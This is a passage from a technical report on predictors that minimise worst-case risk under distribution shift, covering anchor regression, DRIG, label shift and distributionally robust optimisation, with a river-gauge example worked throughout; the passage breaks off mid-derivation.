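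Kennerberg and Wit (2023), in *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients*, allow coefficients to vary at random and shifts to act on any variable, including $Y$. Their model is

$$\begin{pmatrix} Y \\ X \end{pmatrix} = B \begin{pmatrix} Y \\ X \end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon + A,$$

where $B$ is a random matrix of coefficients, $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $A$ is the shift. They assume that:

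- $B$ and $\varepsilon$ have the same joint distribution in every environment;
- the equations always have exactly one solution;
- the noise and the shift are uncorrelated given $B$;
- all variables have finite second moments.

The training data come from one environment without shifts, in which a linear predictor with coefficients $\beta$ has risk $R_0(\beta)$, and from several environments with shifts $A_1, \dots, A_k$, in which it has risks $R_1(\beta), \dots, R_k(\beta)$. The worst case runs over all shifts that are at most $\gamma$ times as strong as a weighted combination of the observed ones, where strength means the matrix of second moments given $B$ and the squared weights add up to one. Kennerberg and Wit show that the worst-case risk is

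$$\max_{i}\; \big[\gamma R_i(\beta) - (\gamma - 1) R_0(\beta)\big].$$

This holds because the predictor's error is $v(\varepsilon + A)$, where the row vector $v$ depends only on $B$ and $\beta$. The noise contributes the same amount, $R_0$, in every environment. The product of noise and shift averages to zero, so shift $i$ contributes $R_i - R_0$. A shift with $\gamma$ times the second moments contributes $\gamma$ times as much, so the total is $R_0 + \gamma(R_i - R_0)$, the expression in the brackets.

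For combinations of several shifts, the calculation also treats the observed shifts as uncorrelated, which isn't among the stated assumptions. Their follow-up, *Constructive and consistent estimation of quadratic minimax* (Kennerberg and Wit, 2024), avoids this by comparing each new shift with a single observed one. They find that the worst-case risk over new shifts no stronger than an observed shift is the largest of the observed risks.

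In the river example, let $\theta$ vary from day to day with mean 1 and variance 1, perhaps because soil moisture varies. The parent predictor then has risk $R_0 = 2$. In a second environment, the reservoir makes releases with $d = 1$, and the predictor's risk is $R_1 = 3$. For releases up to eight times as strong, the formula gives a worst-case risk of $8\cdot 3 - 7\cdot 2 = 10$. The gauge has risk 1 in both environments, so its worst-case risk is also 1. The best mixture puts a weight of $10/11$ on the gauge and has a worst-case risk of 0.91.

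The minimising coefficients are unique except in special cases, but finding them generally requires numerical root-finding. *Worst-risk minimization in generalized structural equation models* (Kennerberg and Wit, 2023) shows that, for a single fixed combination of shifts, the coefficients have an explicit formula much like that of least squares.

The first assumption excludes the paved fields. It allows the coefficients to fluctuate but requires their distribution to be the same in every environment. If paving raised the mean of $\theta$ from 1 to 3, the parent predictor's risk would rise from 2 to 6 even without any shift $A$, and the formula would not account for the increase.

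Du and Xiang address lasting changes like this one when covariates from the new environment are available. In the river example with a fixed $\theta$, we can regress the gauge on the rainfall after the paving without measuring river levels. The slope is $\theta$, because the gauge reflects the river's new response to rainfall. The predictor $0.5\,\theta X_1 + 0.5X_2$ then has risk 0.5 for every $\theta$, half the risk of using the gauge alone. Du and Xiang prove that, in a class of linear models, such relations between the regression for $Y$ and a regression among the covariates also hold in new environments. Two training environments are usually enough to learn such a relation.

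The method needs a child of $Y$ whose own assignment hasn't changed. If $Y$ has no children, the covariates contain no information about the new coefficient. Du and Xiang call this case ill-posed, since the same covariates are compatible with arbitrarily different outcomes.

### Predicting causes from effects

Doctors often infer a disease from its symptoms, which are its effects. An epidemic changes how common the disease is, but it need not change how often an ill person coughs. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) study this situation, usually called label shift, in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*. Under label shift, the frequency of each outcome changes, but the distribution of the covariates given the outcome stays the same. In this report's terms, this is an intervention on $Y$ only.

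A predictor's risk is then the average of its risks on each class of outcome, weighted by how common each class is. If the classes can have any frequencies, the worst case is that every example comes from the class the predictor handles worst, where its risk can be much higher than its average risk. Zhang and colleagues report that a standard image classifier had an error rate of about 24% overall on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but about 80% on some classes.

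Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, derive the optimal predictor. Let $\eta_y(x)$ be the probability of class $y$ given covariates $x$ in the training data, and $\pi_y$ the frequency of the class there. For losses such as the Brier score, under which the true probabilities are the best forecast, the minimax predictor has the form

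$$\hat f_y(x) \;\propto\; \frac{g^*_y}{\pi_y}\,\eta_y(x),$$

where $g^*$ is the least favourable set of class frequencies. Dividing by $\pi_y$ removes the training frequency, and multiplying by $g^*_y$ puts the least favourable one in its place. The result is what Bayes' rule would give if the classes really had the frequencies $g^*$.

Suppose that 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a certain symptom, and that 1% of the training patients are ill. In the training data, the probability of illness is 8.3% with the symptom and 0.1% without it. Using these probabilities as forecasts gives a Brier risk of 0.009 on the training data, but 0.86 if everyone is ill. By symmetry, the least favourable frequency of illness is one half, which gives forecasts of 90% and 10%. Their risk is 0.09 among both the ill and the healthy, so it stays the same however common the illness is. No forecasts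 do better when half the patients are ill, so these are minimax.

Since the disease has no observed causes here, a predictor that uses only causes must give everyone the same probability. The best guarantee it can achieve is 0.25, by forecasting 50% for everyone.

The minimax forecast has about ten times the training risk of the ordinary forecast, and it only becomes the better choice once about one patient in ten is ill. If records of new patients' symptoms are available, there is no need to prepare for every frequency of illness, because Zhang and colleagues describe methods that estimate the new frequency from covariates alone. In the example, if a share $q$ of the new patients have the symptom, the share who are ill is $(q - 0.1)/0.8$, which is one half for $q = 0.5$. But if a new strain caused the symptom in only 50% of ill people, the same calculation would give one half when in fact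 everyone was ill.

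## Which predictor is best when shifts are bounded?

If the gauge in the river example can be off by any amount, the parent predictor is the best choice. But real gauges are rarely off by a hundred times their usual error, and if we can bound the offset, we should still use the readings. For linear models with shift interventions, an exact formula gives the best weight for each covariate.

### The formula

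Kostin and colleagues derive it in the model

$$X = \eta + \Delta, \qquad Y = \beta^\top X + \xi.$$

- $\beta$ contains the causal coefficients, with a zero for every covariate that is not a parent of $Y$.
- $\Delta$ is the shift in the covariates. It includes whatever reaches one covariate by way of another.
- $\eta$ is what the covariates would be without the shift.
- $\xi$ is the part of $Y$ that the causal function misses, with variance $\sigma_\xi^2$.

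The noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ have mean zero and the same joint distribution in every environment, and they may be correlated with each other. The shift is independent of both. Let $\Sigma_\eta$ be the covariance matrix of $\eta$, and $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$ the vector of covariances between the components of $\eta$ and $\xi$. This vector is nonzero if there is hidden confounding. It is also nonzero if some covariate is an effect of $Y$, because the noise of $Y$ then enters that covariate.

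A matrix $M$ limits the strength of the shift:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top] \preceq M.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that for every vector $w$, the mean square of $w^\top\Delta$ is at most $w^\top M w$. By choosing $M$, an analyst can allow large shifts in one covariate and none in another. A constant offset of 3 counts the same as a random offset with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

A linear predictor with coefficients $b$ has the error $(\beta-b)^\top(\eta+\Delta)+\xi$. When we square this and take the mean, the products of $\Delta$ with $\eta$ and $\xi$ drop out, and the risk is

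$$(\beta-b)^\top\big(\Sigma_\eta+\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]\big)(\beta-b) + 2(\beta-b)^\top\Sigma_{\eta\xi}+\sigma_\xi^2.$$

For every $b$, this is largest when $\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]=M$. All linear predictors thus have the same worst case, and the minimax predictor among them is simply the least-squares regression for that case. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$b_M = \beta + (M+\Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\,\Sigma_{\eta\xi}, \qquad \text{with worst-case risk } \; \sigma_\xi^2 - \Sigma_{\eta\xi}^\top (M+\Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}.$$

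With $M = 0$, the coefficients are those of least squares on unshifted data. As $M$ grows without limit in every direction, the inverse shrinks to zero, leaving only the causal coefficients. Between these extremes, the causal function has risk $\sigma_\xi^2$, which is higher than the minimax risk unless $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$ is zero.

If $M$ grows in only some directions, the correction can remain. In the example of two neighbouring valleys, regional weather raises both rainfalls by the same amount. As the bound on regional weather goes to infinity, the formula's coefficients approach $1.5$ and $-0.5$, while the causal ones are $1$ and $0$.

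The formula also covers nonlinear predictors if $\eta$ and $\xi$ are jointly Gaussian and the class includes a Gaussian shift with second moment $M$. Least squares then gives the conditional mean in the worst case, so no other function of the covariates has a lower worst-case risk. (If every offset is constant and can never exceed a known size, a nonlinear rule can do somewhat better.)

### How much weight the gauge deserves

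Now let the gauge be off by $s$ with $\mathbb{E}[s^2] \le m$. Substituting the assignment of $Y$ into that of the gauge gives $X_2 = X_1 + e_Y + e_2 + s$. The causal coefficients are $(1, 0)$, $\xi$ is $e_Y$, and

$$\Sigma_\eta = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{\eta\xi}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&m\end{pmatrix}.$$

The correction is $-1/(2+m)$ for rainfall and $+1/(2+m)$ for the gauge, so the minimax predictor is

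$$\hat Y = X_1 + \frac{1}{2+m}\,(X_2 - X_1), \qquad \text{with worst-case risk } \frac{1+m}{2+m}.$$

The difference $X_2 - X_1$ equals $e_Y + e_2 + s$, whose mean square is $2+m$ in the worst case. Only 1 of that comes from the river, so the forecast's weight on the difference should be $1/(2+m)$.

| $m$ | Weight on the gauge | Minimax worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of $X_1$ | Worst-case risk of $0.5X_1+0.5X_2$ |
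|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 25 |

So the parent predictor is not minimax at any finite $m$, but the avoidable fraction of its risk is $1/(2+m)$, which falls from a quarter at $m = 2$ to one percent at $m = 98$. At $m = 98$, an analyst who has another reason to doubt the gauge might as well leave it out.

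Shifts in the rainfall make no difference to these numbers, because the two weights still add up to one.

Unrecorded releases from the reservoir do make a difference. Kostin and colleagues exclude shifts of $Y$, but the calculation extends to them. Let the releases have mean square at most $d$ and be uncorrelated with the offset. As a measurement of the river, rainfall then has an error with mean square up to $1+d$, and the gauge one with mean square up to $1+m$. The best weight on the gauge and the worst-case risk are

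$$c = \frac{1+d}{2+d+m}, \qquad \frac{(1+d)(1+m)}{2+d+m}.$$

If $d = m$, the weight is one half, and the ordinary regression on both covariates is minimax however large the common limit is. At $d = m = 8$ its worst-case risk is 4.5, and the parent predictor's is 9. The choice therefore depends on how far the gauge can shift compared with the river, and a large $m$ favours the parent predictor only if $d$ is much smaller.

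### Anchor regression

Using the formula directly requires knowing the causal coefficients, the two covariances and $M$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues' anchor regression avoids this by treating differences within the training data as a sample of future differences. It needs an anchor variable $A$, such as the laboratory or year each record comes from, but only for training.

For a predictor with coefficients $b$, let $r = Y - b^\top X$ be the residual and $P_A r$ the part of it that a linear regression on the anchor predicts. Anchor regression chooses $b$ to minimise

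$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

If $A$ is an environment label, $P_A r$ is the average residual in each environment. The first term then measures the scatter within environments, and the second measures how far off the predictor is on average in each. The analyst chooses $\gamma \ge 0$, the relative weight of the second term.

Suppose that two teams maintain the gauge. One always mounts it too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, and each is responsible for half the records, so $X_2 := Y + e_2 + A$ with $A = \pm 1$. The predictor $(1-c)X_1 + cX_2$ has an average error of $-c$ for one team and $+c$ for the other. The objective is

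$$(1-c)^2 + c^2 + \gamma c^2,$$

and its minimum is at $c = 1/(2+\gamma)$. This is the minimax weight for $m = \gamma$. The analyst has found it without knowing which covariate is the cause, or even that the teams differ in how they mount the gauge.

Three values of $\gamma$ correspond to standard methods:

- At $\gamma = 0$, anchor regression subtracts each environment's average from all variables and then runs least squares. This is "partialling out" the anchor. In the example, the gauge gets weight $1/2$.
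- At $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the result is least squares on the pooled data. The gauge gets weight $1/3$. Pooling records from both teams therefore already gives some protection, against offsets as large as those in the records.
- As $\gamma \to \infty$, the method approaches two-stage least squares if that has a unique solution. The weight on the gauge goes to zero.

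The predictor is easy to compute by splitting each variable into its environment average and the remainder, multiplying the average by $\sqrt\gamma$, adding the remainder back, and running ordinary least squares. When $\gamma > 1$, this exaggerates the differences between environments before the fit.

### Why the penalty equals a worst case

The agreement between $\gamma$ and $m$ in the gauge example is an instance of a general theorem. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that the covariates, $Y$ and any hidden variables follow linear assignments with noise vector $\varepsilon$. In the training data, the anchor adds $GA$ to the assignments, where $G$ is an unknown matrix and $A$ is independent of $\varepsilon$. In the test data, a shift $v$ takes the place of $GA$. Then for *every* $b$,

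$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-P_Ar)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_Ar)^2\big] \;=\; \sup_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-b^\top X)^2\big],$$

where the supremum is over shifts uncorrelated with $\varepsilon$ that satisfy $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq \gamma\, G\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,G^\top$. So $\gamma$ is the factor by which the second moment of a future shift may exceed that of the shifts in the training data. Setting $\gamma = 9$ prepares for shifts three times as large.

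For the proof, solve the linear equations. The residual under a shift $v$ is $w^\top(\varepsilon + v)$, where the vector $w$ depends only on $b$ and the coefficients of the model. Its mean square is $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(w^\top v)^2]$. In the training data, the part of the residual that the anchor predicts is $w^\top GA$ and the rest is $w^\top\varepsilon$. The first term of the objective is therefore $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2]$, and the second is $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(w^\top GA)^2]$, the largest value that the constraint allows for $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top v)^2]$. ∎

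The analyst does not have to work out $w$ or $G$. The anchor may act on the covariates, $Y$ or hidden variables, so it need not be a valid instrument. The graph may contain loops, as long as the equations have a unique solution.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with one covariate and a hidden confounder:

$$X := A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y := X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $A = \pm 1$ with equal probability and the other variables on the right have variance 1. At test time, a constant $t$ replaces $A$. The slope for a given $\gamma$ is $1 + 2/(2+\gamma)$, and the assignments give the following risks:

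| Method | Slope | $t=0$ | $t=1.8$ | $t=\sqrt5$ | $t=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out ($\gamma=0$) | 2 | 3 | 6.24 | 8 | 28 |
| Least squares ($\gamma=1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma=5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient ($\gamma\to\infty$) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In this example, the anchor estimate with $\gamma = 5$ is minimax for shifts up to $\sqrt5$. Even the exact causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ predicts worse than this estimate until the shift exceeds about 3.5.

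In Kostin and colleagues' formula, anchor regression is the case where $M$ is $\gamma$ times the second moment of the training shifts. The best achievable worst-case risk levels off as $\gamma$ grows, and in the river example it never exceeds 1. In their simulations, the risk of pooled least squares rose linearly with $\gamma$, while the risk of anchor regression stayed nearly flat. That flatness depends on the test shifts having the same directions as the training shifts.

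### Shifts that come in a fixed ratio

The matrix $G$ restricts the directions more than one might expect. Suppose the two gauge teams also run the reservoir. The team that mounts the gauge too high by 1 also releases enough water to raise the river by 1, and the other team does the opposite. The residual of $(1-c)X_1 + cX_2$ then contains $(1-c)A - cA = (1-2c)A$. This term is zero at $c = 0.5$, which also minimises the scatter within each team's records, so anchor regression returns the half-and-half predictor for every $\gamma$, even as $\gamma \to \infty$.

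For shifts that keep the ratio, this predictor has risk 0.5 however large the shifts get, and no other predictor does better if the noises are Gaussian. But it does not protect against a gauge that shifts alone, because the method cannot learn what happens when two variables move separately if its only anchor moves them together.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues call coefficients "anchor stable" if they are the same for every $\gamma$. They prove that anchor-stable coefficients can be interpreted as causal effects under further conditions, including that the anchors act directly on every covariate and that effects don't cancel exactly. The example violates both of these conditions.

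More anchors cover shifts in more directions, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that including an anchor for a disturbance that will not recur can make the predictor needlessly conservative.

### Learning from changes in variance

The penalty in anchor regression depends only on environment averages. If the gauge is accurate on average in every year but noisier in some years than in others, the average residual is zero in every year, so the penalty is zero and a larger $\gamma$ has no effect.

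Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method that uses changes in variance as well. They call it distributional robustness via invariant gradients, or DRIG. In their linear model, the coefficients are the same in every environment $e$, but the noise vector $\varepsilon^e$ can have any second-moment matrix $S^e$, subject to one main assumption. There has to be a reference environment, numbered 0, in which the noise is weakest in every direction:

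$$S^0 \preceq S^e \quad \text{for every } e.$$

Let $R_e(b)$ be the risk in environment $e$ and $\omega_e$ weights that add up to one. DRIG minimises

$$R_0(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e\,\big(R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big).$$

The sum measures how much harder prediction is, on average, in the disturbed environments than in the calm one. Kennerberg and Wit's formula for random coefficients contains the same difference, but takes its maximum over environments instead of its average.

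The guarantee follows from the same algebra as for anchor regression. Since each risk has the form $R_e(b) = w^\top S^e w$, the objective equals

$$w^\top\Big(S^0 + \gamma\sum_e \omega_e\,(S^e - S^0)\Big)w.$$

This is the worst-case risk over all test environments where the second moment of the noise is at most the matrix in brackets. As with anchor regression, the shifts may act on the covariates, on $Y$ or on hidden variables. They need not be additive, so this also covers a worn gauge whose noise doubles.

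In this example, the data cover two equally weighted years. The gauge is unshifted in one year and shifted in the other by a random $s$ with mean 0 and variance 1. DRIG minimises $(1-c)^2 + c^2 + \gamma c^2/2$, so $c = 1/(2 + \gamma/2)$. For $m = 8$, setting $\gamma = 16$ gives the minimax weight of 0.1. Anchor regression gives the pooled least-squares weight of 0.4 at every positive $\gamma$. Its worst-case risk at $m = 8$ is 1.8, which is twice DRIG's and well above the parent predictor's.

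If the environments differ only in their means and the reference has no shift, DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective. Otherwise, DRIG can protect against shifts in many more directions. Shen and colleagues point out that with two environments, anchor regression protects against stronger shifts in at most two dimensions, however many covariates there are. DRIG protects against them in every dimension if the second environment disturbed every variable and no disturbance was an exact linear combination of the others.

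At $\gamma = 0$, DRIG is least squares on the reference environment, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is least squares on the pooled data. As $\gamma\to\infty$, it requires the average gradient of the risk to equal the gradient in the reference environment, hence "invariant gradient" in its name, and selects the coefficients with the lowest reference risk that meet this condition. The limit equals the causal coefficients if the training shifts moved the covariates in all directions and did not act on $Y$ or the hidden variables. With one covariate and two environments, this limit is the ratio of differences in second moments that Berarducci and colleagues use.

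Shen and colleagues also give an example in which the covariate $X$ and $Y$ shift together and the true causal coefficient is 2. The second training environment has correlated random shifts in $X$ and $Y$. If the test shifts are as strong as DRIG allows for at $\gamma = 5$, the risk computed from the example's structural assignments is 0.96 for DRIG, 1.01 for anchor regression with the same $\gamma$, 1.05 for pooled least squares and 1.15 for the causal coefficient. The shift in $X$ helps predict the shift in $Y$, and the causal coefficient is the only one of the four predictors that doesn't use this information.

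The assumption of a reference environment can fail. If the gauge wobbles in one year and the reservoir makes irregular releases in the other, neither year has smaller disturbances in every direction. Shen and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough. The environments need only fall into a group with small disturbances and a group with sufficiently larger ones.

### How far can a better predictor be from the causal one?

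For nonlinear models there is no comparable formula, but Christiansen and colleagues limit how different the minimax predictor can be from the causal function $f$. Their Proposition 3.3 concerns any predictor $\hat f$ whose worst-case risk is no higher than that of $f$. For interventions that leave the assignment of $Y$ alone, such a predictor satisfies

$$\sup_{i\in\mathcal I}\;\mathbb{E}_i\big[(f(X)-\hat f(X))^2\big] \;\le\; 4\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi).$$

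This follows from treating root mean squared error as a distance. Under every intervention, $f$ is at distance $\sigma_\xi$ from $Y$. If $\hat f$ is no further from $Y$ than that, the two predictors are at most $2\sigma_\xi$ apart by the triangle inequality, and squaring this distance gives the bound.

In the river example, the bound is 4. With Gaussian noises, the mean squared difference between $X_1$ and any predictor that does at least as well is at most 2, because the gauge is noisy. If the gauge were perfect, $X_2 - X_1$ would equal $e_Y$, and the predictor $X_1 + 2(X_2 - X_1)$ would attain the bound, overshooting the river by exactly as much as $X_1$ falls short of it.

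The bound implies that as the permitted shifts grow in every direction, the coefficients of any competitive linear predictor must approach the causal ones. Christiansen and colleagues use this to prove their result about unbounded shifts.

### The price of a wrong guess

A predictor that beats the causal function does so for a particular intervention class, which the analyst may get wrong. Let $\mathcal{I}_1$ be the class the analyst prepares for and $\mathcal{I}_2$ the class that actually occurs. By Proposition 3.4 of Christiansen and colleagues, if $\mathcal{I}_2$ lies within $\mathcal{I}_1$, the minimax predictor for $\mathcal{I}_1$ has a worst-case risk over $\mathcal{I}_2$ no higher than that of the causal function. This holds because the causal function has the same risk under every intervention, and the minimax predictor does not exceed that risk under any intervention in $\mathcal{I}_1$.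 If $\mathcal{I}_2$ contains interventions outside $\mathcal{I}_1$, the guarantee no longer holds. In their example, the analyst prepares for shifts of a single confounded covariate up to some size $K$, and the minimax predictor's risk grows without limit as the actual shifts increase beyond $K$.

Suppose our hydrologist prepares for $m_0$ and so gives the gauge the weight $1/(2+m_0)$. If the actual limit is $m$, the worst-case risk is

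$$1 - \frac{2}{2+m_0} + \frac{2+m}{(2+m_0)^2}.$$

This is below the parent predictor's risk of 1 as long as $m < 2 + 2m_0$.

| Prepared for | $m=0$ | $m=2$ | $m=8$ | $m=18$ | $m=98$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_0=0$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 25 |
| $m_0=2$ | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.75 | 6.75 |
| $m_0=8$ | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| parents only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There is some room for error, since the actual mean square can be a little over twice the guess before the gauge does more harm than good. But the two kinds of mistake are not equally expensive. Compared with the best predictor for the actual $m$, the wrong guess costs

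$$\frac{(m-m_0)^2}{(2+m)(2+m_0)^2}.$$

Preparing for a limit of 8 when it is actually 2 raises the risk by 0.09, while preparing for 2 when it is 8 raises it by 0.225. Overestimating $m$ can at worst raise the risk to that of the parent predictor, but underestimating it can increase the risk without bound. Guessing high is therefore safer when $m$ is uncertain.

The hydrologist can also be wrong about the *kind* of intervention. If the gauge can jam at its usual average of 0 as well as shift, the parent predictor is minimax again, whatever the limit on the offset. A predictor with weight $c$ on the jammed gauge has risk $1 + c^2$. This risk is 1.25 for the half-and-half predictor and 1.01 for the more cautious one designed for $m_0 = 8$, which therefore does almost as well as the parent predictor, whose risk is 1.

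New covariates can replace some of the guesswork. The mean square of $X_2 - X_1$ is $2 + m$, where $m$ is now the actual mean square of the offset, so we can estimate $m$ from rainfall and gauge records in the new environment without measuring the river. Shen and colleagues extend DRIG in this way, calibrating it with data from the test environment. But releases from the reservoir also increase this mean square, to $2 + d + m$. If it is 10, the best weight on the gauge is 0.1 if the gauge has shifted and 0.9 if the river has. A few measurements of the river would show which one has shifted, and one extension of DRIG uses a small number of outcomes from the new environment in addition to the covariates.

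### Random interventions in simulated models

In *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows*, Visentin and Cheridito (2025) tested how strong interventions have to be before the parents are the better choice of predictors. They randomly generated linear Gaussian models with ten variables. Each possible arrow was present with probability one half, the coefficients were uniform between $-1$ and 1, and the noises had variance 1. The outcomes were variables 5 and 6 in the causal order. They compared a regression on only the outcomes' parents with one on all eight remaining variables.

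Each intervention replaced the assignment of one of those eight variables, chosen at random, with another linear assignment. Visentin and Cheridito measured an intervention's strength by the average absolute difference between the old and new assignments.

Under weak interventions, the regression on all covariates did better than the parent regression. As the interventions got stronger, its worst-case error rose rapidly, while that of the parent regression stayed stable. The river example shows the same pattern, but the simulation also covers less extreme cases. Performance worsened first in the least favourable cases, and Visentin and Cheridito describe median performance as not strongly affected. They conclude that non-causal predictors can still be close to optimal where the expected shifts are mild.

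The design partly explains the median. Without hidden variables, the distribution of the outcomes given *all* covariates depends only on the assignments of the outcomes and of their children. An intervention on any other variable leaves the full regression as accurate as before. Variables 1 to 4 come before the outcomes in the causal order, so they cannot be children, and each of the other four is a child of at least one outcome with probability three quarters. On average, intervening on only three of the eight variables could make the regression less accurate. An adversary would always choose one of these variables, but a random choice usually would not be one of them.

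## How does causal invariance relate to distributionally robust optimization?

Operations researchers have long studied worst-case problems like the ones above, mostly without reference to causes, under the name distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the general problem as

$$\inf_{x}\;\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)],$$

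where $x$ is a decision, $Z$ the uncertain quantities, $\ell$ a loss and $\mathcal P$ the "ambiguity set", the set of distributions to guard against. The usual credit for the idea goes to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much a newsvendor should stock if only the mean and variance of demand are known.

DRO becomes the minimax problem of the earlier sections when the decision is a predictor, the loss is squared error, and $\mathcal P$ contains the distributions that the interventions produce. Causal prediction is therefore a special case of DRO. But most work on DRO uses other sets, and in the river example those sets lead to different predictors, however large we make the sets.

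### Moments and neighbourhoods

Early work on DRO followed Scarf and used moment sets, which contain every distribution with specified means, variances or other moments. Suppose we fix all means and covariances in the river example at their training values. Each linear predictor then has the same risk under every distribution in the set, so the best one is least squares, with weights of 0.5 each on rain and gauge.

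Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can share the same moments, so sets defined by moments always include some distributions that ample data would rule out. This led to sets that contain all distributions within some distance, the radius, of a reference distribution, typically that of the observed data. The radius can shrink to zero as data accumulate. Shrinking it makes sense if the concern is that the sample is too small to represent its source, but less sense if the concern is that someone will move the gauge next year, because collecting more data doesn't make that less likely.

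### Divergence balls

An $f$-divergence, or $\phi$-divergence, measures how much one has to reweight the reference distribution $P$ to obtain another distribution $Q$:

$$D_\phi(Q,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right].$$

The ratio $dQ/dP$ is how many times as likely a case is under $Q$ as under $P$, and $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. Choosing $\phi(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\phi(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the $\chi^2$-divergence (*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2026).

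For the river with Gaussian noises, we can work out the minimax predictor over a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius $\rho$. Take any linear predictor, with a Gaussian error of variance $\sigma^2$. The worst distribution in the ball makes large errors more common, which turns the error into a Gaussian with variance $c\sigma^2$, where

$$\tfrac12\,(c-1-\ln c)=\rho, \qquad c \ge 1.$$

The factor $c$ depends on the radius but not on the predictor. So the linear predictor with the lowest training risk also has the lowest worst-case risk, *at every radius*. (Nonlinear predictors do no better. The worst distribution for least squares leaves the covariates as they were and only widens the errors, so least squares is still the conditional mean there.)

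Moving the gauge by $s$ produces a distribution at divergence $s^2/2$, so a ball of radius 4.5 just contains an offset of 3. At this radius $c$ is about 12.5, and the worst-case risk is 6.3 for the half-and-half predictor and 12.5 for the parent predictor. Under the offset their risks are 2.75 and 1, but the offset isn't the worst case for either. The half-and-half predictor does worst when the river varies much more around the forecast while rain and gauge keep their joint distribution. The variance of the river level given the rain is then 6.8 instead of 1, so someone must have changed the river's own assignment. If nobody can change that assignment, the choice of predictor depends on a distribution that cannot occur.

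Some interventions are missing from the ball. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that under the Kullback-Leibler divergence and some others, an outcome with probability zero in the reference distribution has probability zero throughout the ball. A jammed gauge puts all its probability on one value, which has probability zero under a Gaussian, so no ball of finite radius includes this intervention. In practice the reference is a finite set of records, and the ball contains only reweighted versions of them. A gauge error of 10 therefore has probability zero throughout the ball if it appears in none of the records. With a large enough radius, all the weight can go to the record with the largest error, so the analyst minimises the largest error in the training data.

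### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance allows new values. It is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability from place to place. In the common version with squared costs,

$$W_2(P,Q)^2=\inf\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Z-Z'\rVert^2,$$

where the infimum is over all ways of pairing draws $Z$ from $P$ with draws $Z'$ from $Q$. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), a ball of radius zero around the data gives back the sample average. If the possible values lie in a bounded region, a wide enough ball contains every distribution that puts all its probability on a single point.

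If the gauge is off by $s$, the resulting distribution lies at Wasserstein distance $s$ from the training distribution. If the gauge is jammed at 0, the distance is $\sqrt3\approx1.7$. A large enough Wasserstein ball therefore includes strong interventions, but it also includes distributions that such interventions can't produce. Suppose we want to include a wetter climate that adds 3 to the rainfall. The river and the gauge rise by 3 as well, so the distance is $3\sqrt3\approx5.2$. A ball of that radius also contains a distribution in which the rainfall is 5.2 higher and the river doesn't respond at all. No intervention that leaves the river's assignment alone can produce this distribution. The parent predictor has risk 1 in the wetter climate but $1+27=28$ when the river doesn't respond.

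What happens as the ball grows? Let only the covariates move, and let $R(b)$ be the training risk of a linear predictor with coefficients $b$. Moving the covariates by $\Delta$ changes the error $r$ to $r-b^\top\Delta$. By the triangle inequality for root mean squares, the worst-case risk over a ball of radius $\delta$ is at most

$$\big(\sqrt{R(b)}+\delta\,\lVert b\rVert\big)^2,$$

and an adversary attains this by moving the covariates along $b$, in proportion to the error and with the opposite sign. The penalty falls on every coefficient, whether the covariate is a cause or not. In the river example, the best linear predictor for any radius of 1.58 or more has both coefficients equal to zero. It ignores the rain and the gauge and always forecasts the average.

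*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) describes the general difficulty that a distance ball specifies the size of a shift but not how it arises. A ball wide enough to contain the relevant shifts may also contain shifts that the data-generating mechanism rules out, while a smaller ball may miss relevant ones.

### Errors in the records and changes in the world

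A derivation by Rothenhäusler and colleagues shows how much depends on where a disturbance enters. Suppose that at test time the recorded covariates are $X+\xi$, where the measurement errors $\xi_k$ have mean zero and are independent of one another and of $X$ and $Y$. The cross terms vanish when we square the prediction error and average, leaving

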